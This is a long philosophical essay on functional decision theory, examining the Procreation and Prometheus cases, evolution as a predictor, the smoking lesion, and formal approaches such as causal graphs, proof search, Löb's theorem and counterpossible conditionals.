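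Heighn, writing on LessWrong, thinks the comparison is unfair. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that father and daughter decide alike. The FDT agent then compares $99,000 for having the child with $10,000 for refraining. The CDT agent takes her father's decision as given, compares $100,000 with $1,000,000, and refrains. She ends up $901,000 better off than the FDT agent (the post gives $990,000), but Heighn says the two agents faced different problems with different odds. A reader of Schwarz's blog made the same complaint, that the FDT agent has to choose between a bad life and no life, while the CDT agent chooses between a bad life and a good one.

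In *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 1*, Heighn reverses the case by giving the agent a father who followed CDT. Heighn says that an FDT daughter would refrain and live happily, while a CDT daughter would refrain and not exist. This can't be right as stated, because a CDT father avoids the misery whichever theory his daughter would have followed, so neither daughter exists. If he has a child by mistake, both daughters refrain and have good lives. Either way, the two daughters tie. In the original case, the FDT father has a child whichever theory she will follow, and a CDT daughter has a better life than an FDT daughter. Schwarz's claim is therefore correct as long as we hold the father fixed.

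In Heighn's other variant, Procreation*, the father followed the same decision procedure as his daughter, so his procedure varies with hers. With our figures and *p* at 0.9, the FDT daughter's policy is worth 60 and the CDT daughter's is worth 10, which Heighn counts as a win for FDT. A reader objected that the daughter already exists, so the win depends on her caring how many possible courses of events contain her. Heighn answered that if she exists and decides exactly as her father did, she will have the child, and so she isn't a CDT agent. That is true if the match is perfect. But at *p* = 0.9, some CDT daughters do exist because their fathers decided differently. The objection is about these daughters, who have 100 each, while the FDT daughters have 60.

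Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" dilemmas, where the outcome depends on nothing but the agent's actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma. Schwarz replies that this use of "depends" already presupposes FDT's view of dependence. A causal decision theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair in this sense, because the payoff also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. The same goes for Procreation*, where the two sides disagree about whether the daughter's existence depends on her own behaviour and so can't agree on whether the case is a fair test.

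Heighn's opponent, who posts as omnizoid, rejects this way of choosing a theory. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid imagines a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. FDT agents would lose out, but nobody would take this as evidence against FDT. On omnizoid's view, once a person exists, it doesn't matter to her what proportion of people like her exist, and harming herself for no possible benefit is irrational however well such people do on average. This view is consistent, but it also makes Schwarz's observation about miserable lives irrelevant, so the argument against FDT then rests on the judgement that the daughter harms herself for nothing.

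Heighn argues in *The Omnizoid Heighn FDT Debate 3* that asking what kind of agent to be is the same as asking what to do, because an agent can only do something by having a decision procedure that outputs it. It doesn't follow that having the procedure is worth the same as acting on it. If the daughter's father had the procedure too, having it may be worth a life to her, but acting on it now leaves her 40 worse off.

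### The same function and the same input

All of these figures assume that a father and a daughter can run the same function on the same problem. Noah Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* explains that a deterministic decision process returns the same result when it receives an identical problem at another time or place. The input includes only what is relevant to the problem, so it doesn't matter that the father chose a generation earlier. But everything relevant has to match, and for the daughter this includes what she believes about her own father.

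A commenter named James argued on Schwarz's blog that the father's choice doesn't match the daughter's. The daughter has a child because her own existence seems to depend on it. If her father had no similar reason, then under FDT he would have avoided the misery and had no daughter. Schwarz answered that he had never said the father faced the same choice, only that the daughter has reason to believe he did. This removes the contradiction, since people can have good reasons for false beliefs. But a careful daughter can follow James's reasoning too. If she thinks her father had no views about how *his* father decided, she should conclude that he wasn't following FDT or that he made a mistake. Her *p* is then close to zero, so under FDT she should not have a child.

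So for *p* to be high, her father must have had the same kind of reason that she has, which means he believed his own father had followed FDT. The grandfather needs the same belief about his father, and so on. Another commenter, artifax, traced the family back to an ancestor with no FDT parent. That ancestor would have avoided the misery, so nobody after him would exist. Artifax concluded that if every generation certainly uses FDT and exists only because the previous one chose to have children, no FDT agent could ever face the problem. Schwarz replied that he had always meant the uncertain version.

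The uncertain version can be consistent if the first ancestor doesn't know she is the first. Suppose each member of a family knows only that she is in one of its first ten FDT generations, and that the founder's parents had her for ordinary reasons. Everyone then has the same evidence and the same *p* of 0.9. If the function returns "have the child", all ten generations exist and each gets 60. If it returns "refrain", the founder gets 100 and has no descendants. The version stops being consistent once people learn which generation they are in. The founder then refrains because she knows that her parents didn't run her function. "I am in the first generation" and "I am in the second" are different inputs, so FDT no longer requires the same answer from mother and daughter.

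Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in such cases. He is right if we average over the people who live, since the average is 60 in families that have children and 100 in those that don't. If we instead average over all ten places in the family and count an empty place as 0, the averages are 60 and 10, which favors having children. The disagreement about Prometheus's unused blueprints is the same. A reader of Heighn's post also pointed out that the daughter is condemning her descendants to misery, and that their being glad to exist once they do is not obviously a reason to create them. An agent who cares about her descendants would need to take that into account.

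The father's decision can be correlated with his daughter's even though he never simulated her, just as two calculators agree without modelling each other. The same reader doubted this. But calculators have only the sum to deal with, while a real father chose with a different partner, a different income and different ideas about family life, and very few people decide such things by a theory they could write down. One commenter under *You're in Newcomb's Box* guessed that the logical correlation between ordinary people's decisions is low, though he said this was only an intuition because he didn't know how to calculate it. If he is right, *p* will rarely get near 0.4.

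### Evolution as creator

The second half of HonoreDB's post replaces Prometheus with natural selection. We say that a knife has a handle so that we can hold it without cutting ourselves, and that people have eyebrows to keep sweat out of their eyes. Both statements explain why a thing exists by what it will later do. HonoreDB thinks one-boxers should take such explanations literally, since one-boxers already say that box B is full *because* they are going to leave box A behind. The answer to "why do I exist?" would then be "because you are going to have lots of children".

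Cheating, rape and murder have sometimes helped people leave more descendants, so the argument has the repugnant implication that an agent has some reason to commit them to avoid never having existed. HonoreDB did not want anyone to accept this conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

The simplest reply was that evolution doesn't model anybody. Prometheus guessed what each embryo would do as an adult, but natural selection is just some organisms reproducing and others not, and nothing in it computes what a person born today will decide. HonoreDB answered that a predictor doesn't have to be intelligent or even know that it is predicting. Suppose Omega finds the past player who most resembles the agent and fills box B if and only if that player took one box. If players who resemble each other agree 95% of the time, one-boxing appears to be worth $950,000 and two-boxing $51,000.

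A reader who did a similar calculation then showed what changes when the past players are the agent's own parents. They must have reproduced, or she wouldn't exist. So the box is certainly full, and she compares $1,000,000 with $1,001,000. Nothing she does now can add to the behaviour that mattered to her birth. But this reply depends on updating on her existence, and anyone who refuses to update that way for Prometheus can't do so for evolution. She needs a reason to think that her decision and her ancestors' behaviour were never linked.

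### The smoking lesion

Another reader compared evolution to the smoking lesion, where EDT agents give up smoking and CDT and FDT agents don't. In Topper's version the lesion is a gene. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers carry the gene, and that 90% of carriers and 1% of everyone else get cancer, whether or not they smoke. An untested EDT agent calculates that her risk is 72.2% if she smokes and 18.8% if she doesn't, even though smoking has no effect on her risk. Topper adds that, by the same reasoning, EDT agents would avoid coffee if the gene gave people a taste for it. Schwarz points out that some philosophers, including Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, defend EDT by arguing that a case that really worked like this would have to be very unusual.

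In the evolution case, we replace the gene from the smoking problem with one that inclines people to put other things ahead of reproduction. Carriers were less likely to have been born, because their ancestors probably carried it too. Defying one's instincts corresponds to smoking, and never having been born corresponds to cancer. An agent who has children to avoid turning out to be a carrier makes the same mistake as the smoker who quits. She has even less excuse, because the smoker doesn't yet know whether she will get cancer, while the agent already knows she was born.

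One commenter thought the comparison with the smoking gene missed a difference. The smoking gene works through an urge, so once the agent has noticed the urge, her final decision tells her nothing more about the gene. In Newcomb's problem, however, the prediction is about the final decision, and whether people reproduce also depends on what they finally decide. Another reader answered that the genes she passes on depend on her final decision, but the genes she inherited don't, because she had them before she decided anything.

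### A gene that affects the decision itself

Defenders of HonoreDB's argument then looked for a link between the two. Suppose a gene, G, affects how people reason about having children. If G leads its carriers to decide against children, the agent's ancestors who had G would have done so, and she wouldn't exist. Under FDT, her deciding to have no children would then also settle what G did in her ancestors.

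The reply on LessWrong was that this is false, since her ancestors had G and reproduced anyway, and she exists. That again relies on her knowing that she exists. A better reply is that a gene is only one of many influences on how a person decides, along with her upbringing, her circumstances and the arguments she has heard, and so is not a decision function. Under FDT, she supposes that the whole function gives a different output for the input she actually has. Her ancestors had different inputs (they had never come across HonoreDB's argument, for example) and presumably didn't use FDT.

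A commenter made the point in terms of "screening off", meaning that one fact makes another uninformative. If we know which theory the agent follows and what problem she is applying it to, learning whether she has G doesn't help us further predict what she will do. The exception would be a gene that made people adopt the theory, and the commenter suggested that we might call such a gene "intelligence".

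It is also unclear which decision the ancestors are supposed to have shared with her. For most of history, people who had sex often had children whether or not they wanted them. One reader suggested, half seriously, that the way to satisfy evolution was to pursue sex and status and use contraception. The suggestion has some merit. If the agent and her distant ancestors shared any decision function, it was probably about sex, and its output for "should I have a child, given that I can easily avoid it?" had little to do with whether they reproduced.

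The argument would work on a planet that one reader imagined, where conditions stay almost the same for an enormous number of generations. Every few generations the environment resets and only spores survive, so nobody can build on earlier discoveries or leave a message. An inhabitant who works out HonoreDB's argument can be fairly sure that her ancestors worked it out in the same circumstances. She can then infer their decision from her own. If FDT is right, her decision also determines theirs, in the sense that one calculator's answer determines the answer of another doing the same sum. Another commenter thought that our own descendants might be in a similar position if enough generations had children because of this argument, even if the first generations were wrong to accept it.

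A further comment explains why such control is so rare. An agent can seem to control her ancestors' behaviour only while she is unsure what they did and knows a regularity linking their behaviour to hers. The more she learns about them by other means, the less her decision adds to what she knows about their behaviour. The commenter compared this to voting. A voter who knows nothing about other people except that they tend to think as she does can treat her choice as deciding many votes, but most voters already know a lot about how others will vote.

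### What selection among policies can show

Topper puts FDT in an evolutionary environment, where it competes directly against other decision theories, and argues that it does well on classic problems in game theory. The reason for such a contest is that all the theories are attempts to maximize expected utility, so we should use whichever does this best until a better one comes along.

A contest of this kind can show which policies spread given certain opponents and payoffs, but not that each act of a successful policy is good for the agent who performs it. In the family of ten generations, the function that returns "have the child" leaves ten people with 60 each, while the alternative leaves one person with 100. The first function does far better if we count descendants, but everyone who runs it is worse off than the founder who refrained.

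The success of cooperative or defiant behaviour in nature also doesn't show that FDT produced it. Schwarz argues that natural selection could have reached the same behaviour by changing what animals and people care about, as with his proud victim of blackmail. Heighn objects that this is like improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win, because it leaves the original problem, with the original preferences, unsolved. That is a reasonable complaint about CDT. But natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, whether it comes from a better decision theory or a stronger sense of pride, so a biologist could not tell from the behaviour which theory was correct.

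A simulated population could meet the conditions that human families do not. If offspring inherited their parent's decision function exactly and played the same game with the same information, each agent's existence would depend on what her own function returns, as it does for the creature on the unchanging planet. This would follow from the exact copying and identical inputs, not from the population having evolved.

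### Dependence and correlation

Heighn applies the same distinction to a creator. If the creator predicts what someone will do by working through her decision procedure, then she makes her decision in his head as well as later in life. MacAskill challenges this distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a physical process S, like the lesion, that tends to cause both one-boxing and money being in the box. On its own, S gives an FDT agent no reason to take one box. Next, he supposes that a person looks at S and puts the money in if S indicates a one-boxer. MacAskill thinks FDT's defenders would then switch to one-boxing, although it seems arbitrary that the person's involvement should matter.

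Heighn answers that it doesn't matter, and that an FDT agent takes both boxes in each case. The person reads S and doesn't compute the agent's function, so her finding is "just a correlation". On omnizoid's view, the person's report depends on whether the agent will take one box because of the lesion. But the report would be the same if the agent had S and took both boxes anyway.

This suggests a test of whether a creator's behaviour depends on the agent's policy. It does if he would have acted differently had her decision function returned a different act for the situation in question, with her genes, upbringing and appearance unchanged. If he would have acted the same and been wrong about her, his behaviour is only correlated with her policy.

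| What led to the agent's creation | If her function had returned something else |
|---|---|
| Prometheus worked through her reasoning | He would probably have filed her blueprint away |
| Prometheus checked her blueprint for a gene | He would have created her and been wrong |
| Her father ran her function on the same evidence | He would probably have had no child |
| Her father ran her function, but on different evidence | He could have decided just as he did |
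| Her ancestors reproduced for reasons of their own | They would have reproduced anyway |
| Her ancestors lived on the unchanging planet and reasoned as she does | Her line would probably have died out |

MacAskill's other worry is about borderline cases. If we make S gradually more complicated until it amounts to a predictor, there must be some tiny change at which FDT switches from taking two boxes to taking one. Heighn replies that tiny changes often alter a decision. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, FDT switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, and in Procreation it switches when *p* passes 0.4. Heighn's reply works if dependence comes in degrees and we can measure it, but it is less convincing if, as MacAskill thinks, the physical facts don't determine which function a process computes.

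Heighn discusses a foreign calculator that reverses every minus sign. Heighn says it computes a different function from ours but has to work out the ordinary answer first, so the two calculators share part of their computation and still depend on each other. A reader asked why we shouldn't say instead that our calculator works out the foreign answer and then removes the sign. The choice doesn't matter for the test, since the calculators have a computation in common either way. But a creator may share only part of an agent's reasoning, and we would need to know whether that part affects the decision the creator cares about.

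Past predictions won't always distinguish the two kinds of creator, because a gene test and a simulation could have the same record. But their predictions can differ when the agent's reasons change. Suppose she hears a new argument and changes her mind. A creator who had worked through her reasoning, and knew she would hear the argument, would have foreseen this, while one who had checked for a gene would have made the same prediction as if she had never heard it.

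## Calculating the supposition by causal graphs and by proof search

A creator's behaviour depends on an agent's policy if he would have acted differently had her decision function returned a different act. We can judge this by common sense when the creator is Prometheus, but a decision theory needs a way to calculate it. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) tried two methods, one using causal graphs and the other searching for proofs, and they say that neither fully works.

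### A graph for Prometheus

The graphs are like the one in FDT's formula. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. The agent sets the node for her decision function's output to a chosen value, removes any arrows leading into it, and works out what changes in the nodes that depend on it, directly or indirectly.

Suppose that Prometheus infallibly works through the agent's reasoning. From the node for her function's output, one arrow goes to his prediction and another to her act. An arrow also goes from his prediction to whether he makes her, and from there to her act, because somebody who never exists does nothing. Her payoff depends on whether he makes her and on what she does. As before, *V* is the value of existing, and never existing counts as 0. Setting the first node to each output in turn gives these results:

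| Node | Output set to "one" | Output set to "both" |
|---|---|---|
| His prediction | One | Both |
| Does he make her? | Yes | No |
| Her act | Takes one box | None |
| Payoff | *V* + 100 | 0 |

If Prometheus is right only 90% of the time, we add a node for whatever causes his mistakes, with an arrow to his prediction. When *V* is 1,000, the graph gives the familiar averages of 990 for taking one box and 120 for taking both.

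One way to evaluate a supposition under which nobody is there to choose is to set the output of a function instead of the node for the agent's act. Setting that node to "both" would require somebody to be there to take the boxes. The function has an output whether or not anybody lives to act on it, so the node for her act can take the value "none".

The graph also distinguishes the two kinds of creator. If Prometheus checks for a gene, arrows run from the gene to his prediction and to the agent's function. Setting the function's output removes the arrow from the gene to the function but not the one to his prediction, so his prediction doesn't change and the agent takes both boxes.

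### Finding the arrows

We could draw these graphs because the story states how Prometheus decides. Soares and Fallenstein know of no general way to get from a description of the world to the right graph. CDT has a similar problem, since an agent consists of neurons or transistors and somebody has to decide which of them make up "her act". In a longer version of the paper, Soares and Fallenstein mention a machine that might overheat and that needs more computation for some acts than for others. A graph with a single node for the act may leave out the heat that this computation produces.

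Finding the arrows from a decision function is harder, because we have to recognise the same function in different physical things. Two machines may run the same algorithm in different programming languages, or somebody may have disguised one of the programs. In Prometheus's case, the function has to appear both in a living brain and in a god's thoughts about the blueprint of an embryo.

Recognising exact copies of the agent's function would not be enough to build the right graph. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph for this case needs arrows to the opponent's act from both the agent's function and a source of randomness. A program that refers to the agent's function must also change with it, but it is unclear whether the change should spread to a program that merely tends to agree with the function,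 or to a person who relies on a rough model of the agent.

Disputes about FDT are often about this point. For example, Bentham's Bulldog's objection about the gene test and the simulation was in effect about which of them should have an arrow in the graph. A general method for drawing the graph would show whether there is a basis for treating the two differently.

Schwarz also asks whether we can suppose that FDT had recommended a different act in one decision problem while holding fixed its recommendation in another. If we can't, he argues, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

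We can see the danger by giving Prometheus's agent a second choice. After his game, she will find two ordinary boxes with $100 in each, and nobody has predicted what she will do with them. She should take both. If we hold her choice in Prometheus's game fixed at one box, taking both ordinary boxes is worth 0.9 × 1,300 = 1,170, and taking one is worth 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080. But suppose that her function can't return "both" for the ordinary boxes without also returning "both" for Prometheus's. Taking both ordinary boxes is then worth only 0.1 × 1,400 = 140, so she takes one and leaves $100 behind.

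A defender of FDT can give each problem its own node, with no arrow between the nodes, which yields the sensible answer here. However, a single procedure produces both outputs, perhaps by the same steps. It is hard to imagine the procedure returning "both" for one pair of boxes while everything else about it stays the same.

### The world as a program

The second method needs no graph. A post on LessWrong, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, had earlier proposed writing the world as a computer program that runs the agent's own program, A(), wherever something depends on her decision. For an infallible Prometheus, the program might be:

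```
def world():
    if A() == "one":          # Prometheus predicts
        if A() == "one":      # the agent acts
            return V + 100
        else:
            return V + 200
    else:
        return 0              # he makes nobody
```

The first call to A() is Prometheus's prediction and the second is the agent's choice. Both run the same program on the same input, so they return the same act, and the line with *V* + 200 never runs. We can therefore shorten the program:

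```
def world():
    if A() == "one":
        return V + 100
    else:
        return 0
```

Prometheus has to evaluate A() before he decides whether to create anyone. The program reaches the last line only because A() has returned "both", so the branch where the agent is never created still contains the function's output.

In Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, the agent chooses by looking for proofs. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff, it goes through the acts and checks whether Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that if A() returns that act, then the world returns that payoff. It returns the first act for which there is such a proof.

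Let *V* be 1,000 and the list of payoffs be 1,200, 1,100 and 0. There is no proof that either act leads to 1,200, but there is a short proof that "one" leads to 1,100, so the procedure returns "one". The procedure relies on an imaginary device that can tell whether a proof exists, however long it is. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to build a machine that finds it.

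Proof search doesn't require anyone to draw the arrows of a causal graph, because a proof can use any logical connection. For example, if Prometheus runs a program that is written differently from the agent's but provably returns the same act, a proof can use that fact.

Soares and Fallenstein apply the procedure to the researcher who threatens a wealthy AI system with a virus. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are 0 if there is no blackmail, −100 if the system pays and −150 if it receives the demand and refuses. If the system's program returns "refuse", the researcher foresees this and never releases the virus, so there is a proof that refusing leads to a payoff of 0. As in the uncreated branch, the refusal determines the payoff even though it is only predicted and never takes place.

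This arrangement fails if the creator computes nothing about A(). Suppose he makes the agent if and only if her blueprint has a certain gene. The branch in which he doesn't make her no longer contains a call to A() and returns 0 whatever A() would have returned. If the program specifies that she has the gene, the search finds that taking both boxes leads to 1,200, so she takes both. If the program doesn't specify whether she has it, neither act provably leads to a definite payoff, and Soares and Fallenstein's procedure defaults to the act that comes first alphabetically.

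The same thing happens if Prometheus makes unpredictable mistakes in her reasoning. We could rewrite the program to return the averages, 990 and 120, but somebody would have to calculate them first.

The procedure also treats the rest of the program as settled, which other players can exploit. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from the programmer Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a machine each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the machine is a powerful predictor, so he writes 9. The machine foresees this and writes 1. Similarly, an agent who reasons by proof search will meet any demand in her creator's rule that leaves her life worth more than 0. She doesn't consider whether he would have demanded less if agents like her were more stubborn.

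### What follows from a false premise

In the logic of these proofs, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So once we have proved that P is false, the principle of explosion lets us prove "if P, then Q" for any Q.

Schwarz thinks explosion may be fatal to FDT, and points to how mathematicians talk. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. The result would then be a prime larger than the largest prime. They accept this conditional even though its conclusion is contradictory. If FDT's suppositions work the same way, anything would follow from supposing that FDT recommends two-boxing. Box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Prometheus's agent would have to conclude both that she was never born and that she is alive with $200.

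Not every impossible supposition seems to work like this. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P = NP were true, much of the internet's cryptography would fail, and that inference would still seem right even after someone proved that P ≠ NP. But they admit that the conclusion is no more valid than any other in a purely formal sense.

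Proof search relies on the difference between being false and being provably false, which Schwarz sets aside, saying it won't help. If A() will return "one", then "A() returns both" is false, but the agent can draw absurd conclusions from it only if her axioms prove that it is false. The method can therefore work if she can't prove what she will decide before she decides it.

True conditionals alone are a poor guide, as a commenter under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* pointed out with a similar example. Suppose the agent's program relies on the claims that returning "one" leads to a payoff of −1 and that returning "both" leads to 0, so it returns "both". Prometheus then makes nobody and the payoff is 0, so the second claim is true. The first is also true, because its "if" clause is false, so the agent is never created even though her program relied only on true claims.

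### Five dollars or ten

An agent can prove too much about herself even in a simple choice. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an agent who can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Her program looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to *x* dollars and taking the $10 leads to *y* dollars, where *x* and *y* are 0, 5 or 10. She takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is larger than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10. If she searches for long enough, she always takes the $5, though we would expect her to take the $10.

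The reason is Löb's theorem, which states that if we can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", we can prove P. Let P be the claim that taking the $5 leads to $5 and taking the $10 leads to nothing. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because she doesn't take the $10 and anything follows from a false premise. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove P. She finds that proof and takes the $5.

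Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because she has proved that it would bring her nothing, and that claim is true only because she rejects it. Thinking for longer doesn't help her. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, found that the argument works only if she knows that, if there is a proof that the $10 leads to nothing, she will find it before any proof that the $10 leads to something else.

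People have no trouble taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant note that someone who knows she will take it may believe something absurd about taking the $5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. This does no harm, because the $5 still looks like a bad choice. The formal agent chooses wrongly because its absurd belief is about the $10, the better option.

Demski and Garrabrant think that making her slightly uncertain about what she will do often fails to help, since an agent who is 95% sure that she faces this problem can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. They also object to making her act at random now and then so that she learns from experience what each act leads to. In their example, someone applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer can tell whether she is the kind of person who steals. A random theft might be profitable because the interviewer couldn't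 have foreseen it, but a settled policy of stealing would keep her from being hired.

Random acts would mislead Prometheus's agent in the same way. Suppose she normally takes one box but takes both on a whim that Prometheus couldn't have foreseen. She exists and has $200, so taking both looks better to her, but no experiment could show her the outcome in which she is never created.

### Taking the act one has proved one won't take

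A better remedy came from Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these programs with Slepnev. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) describes an agent who first checks whether her axioms prove that she won't take some act. If they do, she takes that act immediately, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. Otherwise, she looks for the payoff that each act provably leads to and chooses the act with the highest payoff.

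An agent whose axioms prove only truths never has to apply the rule, though it sounds perverse. If her axioms proved that she won't take both boxes, the rule would make her take both, and the axioms would have proved something false. So no such proof exists.

Slepnev shows that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor. The text of the world program is enough to prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000 and two-boxing to $1,000. Suppose her axioms also proved that one-boxing leads to $42. The payoff can't be both amounts, so they would prove that she doesn't take one box. Under Nesov's rule she would then take one box, and again her axioms would have proved a falsehood. So $1,000,000 is the only payoff they can prove for one-boxing. By the same reasoning, $1,000 is the only payoff they can prove for two-boxing, so she chooses the larger sum.

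We have now proved what she will do, but she can't use our proof because it assumes that her axioms prove only truths, and that can't be proved from the axioms themselves. Slepnev describes determinism as "just out of the formal system's reach".

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the simple agents he studies, the only search that guarantees the best act is one that works like Nesov's rule. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage her own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that she would keep the rule if she could edit her program. The rule also doesn't extend easily to agents who reason with probabilities, because a policy of taking any act with probability 0 may only raise that act's probability to an infinitely small number.

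Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gets similar protection by going through the payoffs from best to worst. If there were a proof that the agent won't take some act, that act would provably lead to the best payoff on the list. She would then return that act, or another act that provably leads to the same payoff.

This protects only an agent who is examining herself. Suppose an engineer uses the procedure to find the best choice for a simple machine that always takes one box. There is a proof that the machine never takes both, so there is also a proof that taking both leads to 1,200, and the procedure recommends taking both. But Prometheus would never have built a machine that took both. Soares and Fallenstein find the same mistake with a program that always picks the lowest of three payoffs. They ask what it means to say that such a program "chose" the highest, and whether a rock with "Low"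 written on it is an agent.

### "I exist" as an axiom

Nesov's rule is safe only if the agent's axioms are true whatever she decides. An agent looking at Prometheus's boxes also knows that she exists, and it may seem harmless to add this to her axioms. But if Prometheus is infallible, she can now reason as follows:

1. Prometheus made me if and only if A() returns "one".
2. I exist, so Prometheus made me.
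3. Therefore A() returns "one".
4. Therefore A() does not return "both".
5. Therefore, if A() returns "both", the payoff is 1,200.

The last step works whether the payoff is 0 or a billion. In the five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof required Löb's theorem and some knowledge of the search order. Here, an agent who knows the creation rule can write such a proof in a few lines, before considering what is in the boxes.

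If she stops at the first proof she finds about each act, she may take one box, because the world program alone is enough to prove that taking both leads to 0, and she may find that proof first. If she instead goes through the payoffs from best to worst, she starts with 1,200, finds the spurious proof and returns "both".

Nesov's rule now causes the mistake it should prevent. Because the agent has proved that she won't take both boxes, the rule makes her take both. The rule was harmless as long as her axioms were true, but her axiom "I exist" is true only if her function returns "one".

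This causes no contradiction in the world. Prometheus works through her reasoning, including the extra axiom and the rule, and sees that it ends in "both". He files the blueprint away, and the world program returns 0. The mistake is in the reasoning, which starts from "I exist" although no agent with this design ever exists. An infallible Prometheus would never make an agent who combined this axiom with Nesov's rule.

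Other facts besides existence cause the same trouble. When the predictor is infallible, "box B is full" proves that an agent facing transparent boxes takes only B, and "I am in town" proves that Parfit's hitchhiker pays. A commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* warns that, in general, an agent who can work out her own decision can find a spurious argument for any decision. Existence is the easiest of these facts to assume by accident, because no agent has ever observed its own nonexistence.

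A CDT agent can keep "I exist" among her premises. In the longer version of the world program, she changes only the output of the second call to A(), which is her own act, so she compares *V* + 100 with *V* + 200. Supposing that she takes both boxes implies that an infallible predictor made a mistake, but she doesn't derive everything else from that contradiction. The explosion is therefore a problem for theories that evaluate an act by its logical consequences, and it gives her no reason to drop the premise that she exists.

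### Leaving existence out of the premises

An agent who uses proof search can avoid the trouble by starting from the world program alone. She proves that "one" leads to 1,100 and "both" leads to 0. If her axioms are true, Nesov's rule ensures that they don't settle what A() returns, so she never has to apply the rule and chooses "one". Prometheus foresees this and creates her. Once she has decided, she can safely conclude that she exists, because this now follows from her decision.

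No such precaution is necessary with the graph. Whether Prometheus makes her is downstream of the node she sets, so when she sets that node to "both", "he makes her" changes to "he doesn't". In a proof, however, an axiom still holds whatever else we suppose.

Even if the axioms leave out her existence, her observations can still be the input to her function, as they are in Leong's solution to Parfit's Hitchhiker. The world program then describes what Prometheus does when he works out her function's output for the input "Omega has shown me two boxes and told me about Prometheus".

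The agent knows about Prometheus only because Omega told her, and Omega could tell her only because she exists. She therefore has to use what Omega said while disregarding what follows from her having heard it, which is difficult in practice. Demski and Garrabrant raise a broader form of this worry, that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every possible situation, whereas a realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities. For example, someone who has never heard of Prometheus would write a world program without him.

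The argument against the axiom also depends on Prometheus being infallible. If he sometimes makes mistakes, an agent who exists may be one of them, so adding "I exist" causes no explosion. The axiom only removes the branch where she isn't created, and she takes both boxes. If she leaves the axiom out, she takes one. Neither calculation contains a contradiction, so a defender of UDT needs some other reason to prefer the one without the axiom.

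## Impossible worlds, changed meanings and the laws of probability

Causal graphs and proof search are both ways of calculating what follows from an impossible supposition, but neither explains what would make the result true. If philosophers' standard account of what makes conditionals true is right, every counterpossible (a conditional with an impossible antecedent) is true, and FDT has no basis for preferring one act to another.

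### When every answer is true

The account comes from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. A possible world, in their sense, is a complete way things could have been, and some are more similar to ours, or "closer", than others. "If Oswald had stayed at home, Kennedy would have lived" is true if Kennedy lives in all the closest worlds where Oswald stays at home. When the "if" clause is impossible, it is true in no possible world, so nothing can make the conditional false. In *Counterpossibles*, a 2021 survey, Kocurek compares this with the claim that all the zebras in his office are wearing pants, which is trivially true because there are none.

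To see what this does to FDT, suppose that Prometheus is infallible and that existing is worth 1,000 to the agent, so the payoffs on her list are 1,200, 1,100 and 0. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* describes a common way to calculate an act's expected value from conditionals. We multiply each payoff by the agent's probability that she would get it if she chose the act, and add the results. If her function returns "one", then "if it returned 'both', the payoff would be 1,200" is trivially true, as are the same conditionals with 1,100 and 0. If she is certain of all three, "both" scores 1,200 + 1,100 + 0 = 2,300, while "one" scores 1,100. If her function returns "both" instead, "both" scores 0 and "one" scores 2,300, so in either case the act her function doesn't return looks better.

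Being unsure of her own function doesn't help her. If she is 90% confident that it returns "one", "both" scores 0.9 × 2,300 = 2,070, and "one" scores 1,100 + 0.1 × 1,200 = 1,220. The probabilities for each act add up to more than 1, so these totals aren't averages. Kment notes that the calculation works only if the agent is certain that exactly one outcome would follow from each act. An FDT agent can't be certain of that if her conditionals are trivially true, so strictly speaking her acts have no expected values to compare.

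Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT agents have to imagine impossible things too, because they imagine their bodies doing one thing while their decision functions return another. Schwarz denies this. He says that when a CDT agent asks what would happen if she took one box, she imagines a situation in which her function returns "one box", which is an ordinary possibility. If he is right, only FDT needs nontrivial counterpossibles.

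### Williamson's defence

Many people find it hard to believe that every counterpossible is true. In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson uses the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish. He holds that if whales were fish, they would behave differently, and also that if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do now, even though the two claims seem to conflict.

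He thinks they sound like rivals because we assume, as a rule of thumb, that two claims can't both follow from the same supposition if they can't both be true. The rule is reliable for possible suppositions but not for impossible ones. Similarly, "every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false, although there are no golden mountains to make it false.

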